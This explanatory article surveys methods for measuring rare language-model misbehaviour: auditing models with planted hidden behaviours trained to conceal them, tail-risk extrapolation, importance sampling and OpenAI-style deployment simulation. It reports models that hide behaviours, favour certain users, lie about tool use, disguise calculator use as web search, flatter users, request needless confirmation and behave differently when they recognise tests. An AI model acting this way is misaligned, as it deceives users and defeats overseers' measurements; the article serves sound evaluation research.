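An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model over many turns and follows up on what it learns. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such auditors work, using 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B that were each given one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others depend on the context. For example, one group of models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

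The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behaviour, which gave four models per behaviour. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

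| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

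The three most successful tools use another language model to generate a wide variety of inputs. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary conversation. Weaker tools could distract the auditor. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and many pursued ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

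The auditor rarely discovered the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers through ordinary conversation. When the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which supplied the context the auditor had been missing. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

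Success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type best represents a behaviour that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces. A run can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, so the benchmark measures how often auditors miss a behaviour but not how often they raise false alarms.

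Other methods actively try to elicit the behaviour. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends Anthropic's Bloom tool to learn from earlier attempts and steer the model's responses towards the behaviour. This elicited more of the behaviour in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, but it produces examples and doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed dataset can bring out hidden behaviours even if the tester doesn't know the trigger. The paper does not yet compare this method with other auditing methods.

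### Why a discovered slice looks worse than it is

A slice that a tester selects because it looked bad will usually look less bad on new data. Suppose all 400 contexts in the running example had a rate of exactly 2%. The worst of them would typically show 7 cases in 100 conversations, then about 2 in 100 new ones. If the tester instead searched 10,000 separate slices of 100 conversations each, the worst would typically show 9.

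Real exceptions also look worse than they are, mostly when they are weak. A context with a 12% rate that reaches the Bonferroni threshold of 10 cases will have 13.2 cases on average. A context with a 4% rate rarely reaches the threshold, but when it does, its observed rate is at least two and a half times its true rate. Slice discovery adds another bias because the search also chooses the slice's boundaries and can draw them around the failures.

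The tester could correct for every slice in the search. With 10,000 slices, the Bonferroni threshold would rise to 12 cases in 100, which a slice with a true rate of 12% reaches only 55% of the time. This correction isn't possible for many of the newer methods. When a language model reads a batch of responses and proposes a pattern, nobody can count the other patterns it might have proposed.

As in the two-round screening of listed contexts, the usual solution is to search for slices in one sample, test them in another, and correct only for the number of slices tested. With 20 slices and 100 new conversations for each, the threshold is 8 cases, and a slice with a true rate of 12% reaches it 92% of the time. The new sample also gives rate estimates that aren't inflated by the search, provided the tester reports them for every slice tested and not only for those that pass.

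*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after a change, using separate samples of prompts to propose differences and to test them. Where a dataset has no natural categories, the method groups its prompts into contexts by embedding. In each context, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference. Another language model then scores how well responses to new prompts fit the proposal, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. The difference counts as confirmed if these scores separate the two versions after a correction for the false discovery rate. All responses to the same prompt stay in the same sample, because near-identical text in both samples could make a chance difference look confirmed.

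One comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 covered 135 contexts and confirmed a difference in 108 of them on average. Each proposed difference was also measured by how often a randomly chosen response from the version it described would score higher than one from the other version. A useless proposal would get 50%. The average was 74% in the context where the method had found the difference and 69% in other contexts, so most of these differences were general changes in the model. A tester looking for deviating contexts has to check that a confirmed difference is larger in its own context than elsewhere.

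Testing a slice on new data also requires a rule for deciding which new conversations belong to it. A description of the slice can serve as the rule if someone can apply it consistently. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, use a language model to apply the description because a keyword search misses too much. Searching for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss a comment that refers to Muslims only by the country they come from. The tester should fix the rule before grading any new responses and apply it only to the prompts. If the rule also depends on the responses, it can again select conversations because the model failed in them.

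## How can a behaviour be measured when the test sample contains no case of it?

If a behaviour never appears in 40,000 test conversations, its average rate could still be as high as 0.0075%, by the rule of three. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so that rate would mean nearly 190,000 bad replies daily. To learn anything about lower rates, a tester needs more information than a count of zero. Possible sources are the chance each test prompt had of producing the behaviour, a second model that misbehaves more often, and milder versions of the behaviour that do appear in the sample.

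### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that produced a harmless response may still have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, called the elicitation probability, for every test prompt and use the highest values to forecast how the model will behave across far more prompts. The tester can calculate the probability without sampling if the behaviour is writing one fixed sentence, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives each successive token. For behaviours that can take many forms, the tester has to sample repeated responses to each prompt.

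The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Riskier prompts have higher scores. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

which is a straight line with a negative slope *a*. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of *n* prompts will typically have a score that a share 1/*n* of all prompts exceed, so setting *S*(ψ) to 1/*n* gives the forecast

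ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

and the forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of a great many values approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. The two other possible limiting distributions would have curved tails. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training, so the line is a reasonable guess that needs support from the data.

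Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest has 0.1%. A sample of one response per prompt would almost certainly contain no case of the behaviour. The table extends the line through these two points.

| Prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
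| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

The two measured probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. A straight line in ψ means that each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a quarter of its current size.

The tester can also forecast the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each of *n* prompts once:

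1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If the invented line also holds for the less risky prompts, a million conversations would contain about eight bad responses, even though the riskiest prompt would produce one only about 5% of the time.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each prompt, they measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a particular harmful answer. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

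The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must usually have missed by much more. The log-normal baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which lets ordinary prompts determine the shape of the tail. It had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, so it more often erred on the side of caution. Larger test sets made the straight-line method considerably more accurate but hardly helped the baseline.

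The fixed answer is only one of many ways a model can word the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and counted any that contained a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Another experiment, by Jones and colleagues, is closer to a search for deviating contexts. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields like sales and medicine, and tested which ones made Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. When no system prompt in the test set had led to the misaligned choice, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, slightly better than the baseline's 18. The method outperformed the baseline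 by much more when forecasting how common such system prompts were, with an average error of about one order of magnitude compared with four for the baseline.

All these deployments were simulated, and none was more than 1,000 times the size of its test set. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of prompts, but that is also an extrapolation.

### When the riskiest prompts form a separate cluster

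The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Recent production prompts fit this assumption better than prompts a tester makes up, though users can change how they use a model and attackers can adapt to it. Even when the assumption holds, a forecast can fail badly if the most dangerous prompts aren't just extreme versions of ordinary ones.

Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, 1 prompt in 10,000 also contains an unusual code template, and each such prompt has a 50% chance of producing the behaviour. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no template. If it contains none, the ten highest scores lie on the same line as before, and the tester still forecasts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will have an elicitation probability of 2.1%. But about ten of those prompts will have an elicitation probability of 50%, and they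 will produce about five bad responses, while the rest combined produce less than one on average. The line also implies that only 1 prompt in 6.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%, when the true figure is 1 in 10,000.

The remaining tenth of test sets contain at least one template prompt, usually exactly one. If the other nine scores lie on the line, a least-squares fit through all ten forecasts a worst case of more than 99% instead of 2.1%. That forecast is far too high, but the tester can see that one point is well away from the others and investigate it.

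The tester cannot detect the cluster from the first kind of test set. The fit looks good because it describes the sampled prompts well. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one template. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they suggest modelling whether it does. But a statistical test of fit uses only the scores of the sampled prompts, so the tester needs some other reason to believe that the unseen prompts resemble them. The fish recipes and code templates discussed earlier give reason to doubt this, because there a cue raised the rate from nearly zero to several per cent or more, with no gradual increase in between.

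### Sampling from an altered model

The tester may instead want to know how often one particular prompt produces a bad response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single response is a poor guide. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%. The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until each request had about 1,000 samples.

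Ten thousand samples for every prompt would be far too expensive for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an altered version of the model that is more willing to give harmful answers, sample from it, and correct for the alteration. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model writes response *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the altered one does, the estimate from *k* samples of the altered model is

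(1/*k*) × sum of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the grader flags the response and 0 otherwise. The altered model writes each response *Q*/*P* times as often as the original does, and multiplying by *P*/*Q* cancels this out.

The table gives an invented example in which the model can respond to a prompt in only three ways. The true elicitation probability is 0.01%.

| Response | Original model | Altered model | Correction *P*/*Q* | Expected in 500 samples |
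|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 60% | 1.67 | 300 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.009% | 30% | 0.0003 | 150 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.001% | 10% | 0.0001 | 50 |

With the expected counts, the estimate is (150 × 0.0003 + 50 × 0.0001)/500 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. Five hundred samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate probabilities of this order with 500 samples, and that importance sampling generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy. Importance sampling also did at least as well as direct sampling at estimating how often two models flattered users or invented facts, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

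A related approach blends the two models in a series of proportions, measures how often each blend misbehaves, and extrapolates the trend to the original model. Instead of reweighting, it assumes that the trend stays regular up to the original model.

### What reweighting can miss

Importance sampling requires that the altered model can write anything the original can. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be far off if the original model misbehaves in a way the altered one rarely does.

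Suppose the original model in the invented example also gives a third harmful answer, C, 0.09% of the time, while the altered model gives it only 0.01% of the time. The true elicitation probability is now 0.1%. In 95% of cases, 500 samples from the altered model won't include C, and the estimate will stay at about 0.01%, a tenth of the true value. When C does appear, its correction is 9, so a single appearance raises the estimate to about 1.8%. These errors average out over many repetitions, but the tester has only one estimate and will usually be falsely reassured. The 500 samples would include about 200 harmful answers, so it would not be obvious that C was missing.

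Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the altered model close to the original. Their proposals can mix the two models' predictions or switch to the original model partway through a response, and an automatic search chooses the combination that should give the most stable estimates. The search relies on harmful responses it has already sampled, so it can't account for a kind of response that none of the candidate combinations produced.

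Grader errors matter more than usual here. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal in the invented example, then with its correction of 1.67, that refusal adds 0.33 percentage points to the estimate, which is 33 times the original true value. Angell and colleagues list fallible graders as a limitation of their method. They also list its need for access to the model's parameters, which prevents outside testers from applying it to most commercial models.

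A precise estimate for one prompt is also weak evidence about the context it belongs to. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the model's safeguards, and the estimated probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A context made up of these 26 wordings in equal numbers would have a behaviour rate of at least 1% from that rewording alone.

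The researchers therefore combine the estimates for many prompts. If *F*(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

They tested this by using a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the rest, and the predictions were reliable. But a random split puts versions of almost every request in both parts, so the experiment tested new wordings of familiar requests, not new kinds of request. And if no test prompt exceeds τ, *F*(τ) is 1 and the formula predicts zero risk, so the original problem remains.

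### Splitting a rare event into stages

A third family of methods breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It needs a score that measures how severe the behaviour is, not only whether it occurred. With a target score τ and lower thresholds *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on up to *L*ₘ,

P(score ≥ τ) = P(score ≥ *L*₁) × P(score ≥ *L*₂, given ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(score ≥ τ, given ≥ *L*ₘ)

Each factor on the right is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a version that sets each threshold from the scores observed so far.

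RARETRAP, a tool built by Eshra and colleagues, estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output by searching for prompts that pass a series of rising thresholds. It needs only the model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets the first threshold so that the 100 whose responses score highest for length or repetition pass. It then generates 900 new prompts by making small random changes to those 100, rejecting any change that takes the score back below the threshold. The rules for accepting changes are designed to keep the prompts above the threshold in the same proportions as in the original distribution. The tool then sets a higher threshold and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target.

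One run measured repetition in Qwen3-14B's responses on a scale from 0 to 1 that rises as a response reuses more short token sequences. The target was 0.99.

| Stage | Threshold | Share that reached it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 41% | 0.041% |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or 0.041%, from 3,700 responses. The same number of random prompts would contain 1.5 cases on average, and about a fifth of the time they would contain none. The advantage over direct sampling grows as the behaviour becomes rarer, because each further tenfold drop in frequency requires only 900 more responses, while direct sampling would need ten times as many.

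A tester can also split a response into stages instead of searching across prompts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model partway through its responses and takes more samples from the partial responses that seem most likely to end in the behaviour. It samples only from the original model, so it avoids the mismatch that can spoil importance sampling. It helps only if the beginning of a response gives some sign of how it will end.

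### Can the search reach every dangerous prompt?

Splitting works well when severe prompts can be reached through slightly less severe ones. Repetition and length often increase gradually. If a behaviour is either present or absent, there are no intermediate steps unless a grader can score near misses, and even then, a prompt that scores as a near miss may be no closer to one that produces the behaviour.

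The method again has difficulty with an isolated cluster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 prompt in 10,000 contains a code template that always causes endless repetition, but changing any token breaks the template and nearby prompts get ordinary scores. The first 1,000 random prompts will miss the template 90% of the time, and the later stages will then almost certainly miss it too, because they search close to the 100 best prompts. If the first sample happens to include one template, that prompt passes every threshold and adds about 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is ten times the true rate. The method is therefore no better for such prompts than its first 1,000 random draws.

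The search can also stop if many prompts get exactly the same score, because the next threshold may be no higher than the last. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias the estimate and that their tool doesn't correct for them. In one additional run on Qwen3-14B, the threshold failed to rise between stages, and they report no probability for that run.

The result also depends on the vocabulary and length of the random prompts. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a chosen language model. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of severe repetition was 5.0% with one small model's vocabulary and 0.088% with another's. Doubling the prompt length to 80 tokens raised the 0.041% in the table to 1.2%. Eshra and colleagues call these estimates "controlled reference measures". They are useful for comparing models under identical conditions,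 but not for predicting rates in deployment. The tool also keeps the prompts that caused the behaviour, which a developer can examine or use in later tests.

### Checking an estimate nobody can afford to verify

A tester can check the estimated rate of a common behaviour by collecting more conversations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that very rare behaviours need special estimation methods because they seldom occur, and that this also makes it impractical to get a reliable reference value. The paper therefore relies mainly on artificial events with verifiable probabilities, such as whether a particular token appears in a response. These events test the sampling method well, but they are simpler than most behaviours a developer worries about.

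The problem affects the evidence for importance sampling at a probability of 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct samples of 10,000 responses. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, such a sample contains one harmful response on average and none 37% of the time. The researchers excluded requests whose samples contained none, so the remaining reference values are too high on average, at about 1.6 in 10,000. A sample with exactly one harmful response is compatible with any probability from 0.0003% to 0.056%. The close agreement at higher probabilities is better evidence that the method works. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of direct samples could confirm.

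Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four configurations. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the direct sample's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they could check this way.

Probably the most useful check for a tester is to forecast from a small sample and then count cases in a much larger one, as Jones and colleagues did in their experiments. A sample of 100,000 new prompts would expose a cluster that makes up 1 prompt in 10,000, because it would contain about ten of them. It would very probably miss a cluster of 1 in 10 million, although such prompts would occur about 250 times a day at 2.5 billion messages a day.

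## What can real or simulated deployment traffic show?

Once the public starts using a model, its developer gets a very large sample of its behaviour. Before release, the developer can approximate that sample by replaying old conversations and having the new model write the replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and has published a comparison of the rates it forecast with the rates it measured after release.

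### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues cut off past conversations at a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product. They first search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking and add any they find to the list. They then use graders to flag the replies that show each behaviour, and the share flagged is their forecast of that behaviour's rate after release. Once the model is released, they run the same graders on its real replies and compare the rates.

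The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and no user answers it. Any earlier replies come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tool use. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April 2026, after the release but before looking at the real rates.

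### How good were the forecasts?

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts if a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 behaviours. Over three changes of model, the rates of these nine behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

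That difference comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremist content, where no model failed on any of the challenging prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to predict the direction of change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation got the direction right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

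| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

A developer could also assume that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer than this naive forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall. The overall score measures how probable the later observed counts were under each forecast, and it depends mostly on three behaviours. The simulation correctly predicted that one of them, lying about tools, would triple, but it was badly wrong about the other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

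Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the naive forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. The simulation predicted a change that large for 8 behaviours, and it was closer than the naive forecast for only 4 of them. A large predicted change is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't yet a reliable estimate.

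### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated search later found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

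The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the true rate more than tripled.

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, for instance in how tools respond, or because users of the new model write different prompts from users of the old one. To separate these two sources of error, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This simulation uses prompts from GPT-5.4's real users, so any difference from GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the environment, and any difference from the original forecast comes from the prompts.

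The two errors multiply and can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 40 in 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 on the model's own conversations and 20 on older ones. The environment cuts the estimate to a quarter of the real rate, but the older prompts double it, so the forecast is half the real rate.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have made calculator hacking look at least eight times rarer than it was. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a difference between their system for generating replies and the one used in ChatGPT, which they say they have since corrected. Tool use can't be the whole explanation, because the forecast for lying about tools was accurate.

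### How rare can a behaviour be?

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations for three of the four models. A behaviour at that limit would appear once on average in a sample of this size, and 37% of such samples wouldn't contain it at all.

The limit is higher for behaviours that nobody is tracking. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their automated search of 700,000 real conversations would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour expected to occur 20 times has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With up to ten new behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is therefore at most 5%, by a Bonferroni correction. Twenty cases in 700,000 is a rate of 1 in 35,000. The search found nothing new, but this rules out new behaviours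 above that rate only if the search is as sensitive as the researchers assumed.

These limits apply to overall traffic, so the limit for one context depends on its share of that traffic. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 12% of conversations in one context and nowhere else. It reaches an overall rate of 1 in 200,000 only if that context makes up at least 1 in 24,000 conversations. It reaches the limit for new behaviours only if the context makes up at least about 1 in 4,200. If the behaviour also occurs elsewhere, these limits no longer help, because such a small context would hardly change the overall rate.

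When a tester can already describe a rare context, the full traffic contains enough examples of it even if a random sample doesn't. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a context that accounts for 1 message in 24,000 receives about 100,000 messages a day, so the developer could replay 1,000 of them even if most were ineligible. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for this in the estimate. OpenAI has developed a sampling method, LASER, that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. If a behaviour still doesn't appear, a tester would need the extrapolation methods described earlier.

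### Conversations missing from the sample

The main study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, OpenAI employees, users of Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), API traffic, Temporary Chats and conversations with file attachments.

These exclusions can remove whole contexts. Many companies build products on the API with their own system prompts. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a system prompt about code formatting raised the rate of misaligned answers from almost zero to more than 20%. If a customer's product had such a prompt, a simulation based on ChatGPT conversations wouldn't include it.

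Other contexts would be only partly visible. One person who wants help with a blood test may upload the results, while another types the numbers into the chat. If only the typed conversations are visible and the model makes more mistakes with uploaded files, it will look more accurate in medical contexts than it is.

Pooling can make an untested context look safe. In the running example, suppose 40 of the 400 contexts are API products and the sample contains no conversations from them. Each of these contexts gets a shrinkage weight of zero, so its estimate equals the common value. A table of shrunk estimates would then show a normal rate for all 40, even though nobody had tested them. The tester should report the number of conversations beside every estimate and leave the estimate blank where that number is zero.

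### From behaviours to contexts

The 20 categories in OpenAI's study are kinds of behaviour. Each rate is an average over all the sampled traffic, so it doesn't show which contexts the behaviour occurs in.

In the running example, a tester who labels conversations by context can find all four deviating contexts, even when they barely change the total number of bad conversations. Suppose the four contexts together make up 0.1% of traffic, in equal parts, and the tester draws 700,000 conversations at random. About 14,070 would be bad, compared with 14,000 if no context deviated. That difference of 70 is too small to distinguish from chance, which alone produces a standard deviation of about 117. But the sample would include about 175 conversations from each deviating context, and on average 21 of those would be bad, compared with three or four in an ordinary context of that size.

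In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of real conversations where users sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its figure for spirituality as 38%. If relationships made up 15% of guidance conversations and spirituality 5%, roughly in line with the volumes the Indian news site ThePrint gives, the rate in the remaining 80% would be about 4%. The overall rate of 9% would then be about twice the rate in most conversations and well below the rates for relationships and spirituality.

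Anthropic gave priority to relationship guidance, which had three times as many conversations as spirituality but a lower rate of sycophancy. It studied the situations in which Claude gave in to users and created training examples from them. Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and sycophancy also fell in other subjects.

### What would grouping by user add?

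A breakdown by subject can miss behaviour that depends on who is asking. Earlier research found such cases, including a model that learned to encourage harmful plans in a small minority of simulated users. A tester needs several conversations from each user to detect such cases in real traffic.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of all conversations. If the tester has one conversation per user, the data can't show whether every user has a 0.1% risk or whether 1 user in 1,000 gets the behaviour every time. Two conversations per user can separate these possibilities. Let μ be the average rate over users and *A* the variance of the rates between them. If the two conversations are otherwise independent, the probability that both are bad is

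μ² + *A*

If every user has the same risk, *A* is zero and about 1 user in a million would have two bad conversations. If 1 user in 1,000 always gets the behaviour, about 1,000 users in a million would have two.

Someone who asks the same kind of question every day will keep meeting the same failure, so a high number of repeated failures wouldn't prove that the model's behaviour depends on who the user is. To test that, the tester would have to compare users who ask similar things, or keep a request fixed and change only the information about the user that the model is given.

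Some differences in how a model treats users are also intentional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model applies stricter rules to users who are known or predicted to be under 18, and that OpenAI trained it to refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk. A simulation has to give the model the same age and risk information as the real product does. Otherwise, it might replay teenagers' conversations but test how the model treats adults.

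Privacy limits this kind of analysis. Williams and colleagues automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information before their study, and they published only aggregate rates. Without account identifiers, researchers cannot directly link conversations by the same person. A developer could replace each identifier with a random code, but a long series of conversations can identify someone even without a name. Publishing rates for very small groups can also risk identifying people, but a sparse deviation is most likely to go unnoticed in such groups.

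### Learning from users' reactions

Real traffic includes the user's response, which a single simulated reply lacks. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated and to judge whether the assistant had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models. The method then grouped the problems by theme, without a predefined list of failures.

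In one case, a user gave an ambiguous description of an Excel macro, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained. In another case, the assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same question. A grader that reads only one reply, as in deployment simulation, would probably miss the repetition.

Doubling the share of violations makes a search more efficient, but many of the selected conversations may still be harmless. The method is also more likely to find failures that upset people. A user who receives flattery or a convincing false answer may leave satisfied, so a tester can't treat the violation rate among unhappy users as the rate for everyone.

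### When models recognise a test

A test is itself a setting in which a model may behave differently. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its measured rates of bad behaviour may be too low in every context, and comparing contexts won't reveal this. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. They also found that the model's written reasoning mentioned oversight in 62 to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

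This is harder to achieve for agents, because a simulation has to imitate files, websites and other services. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers used another language model to invent the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, showing a judge a real and a simulated session and asking which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

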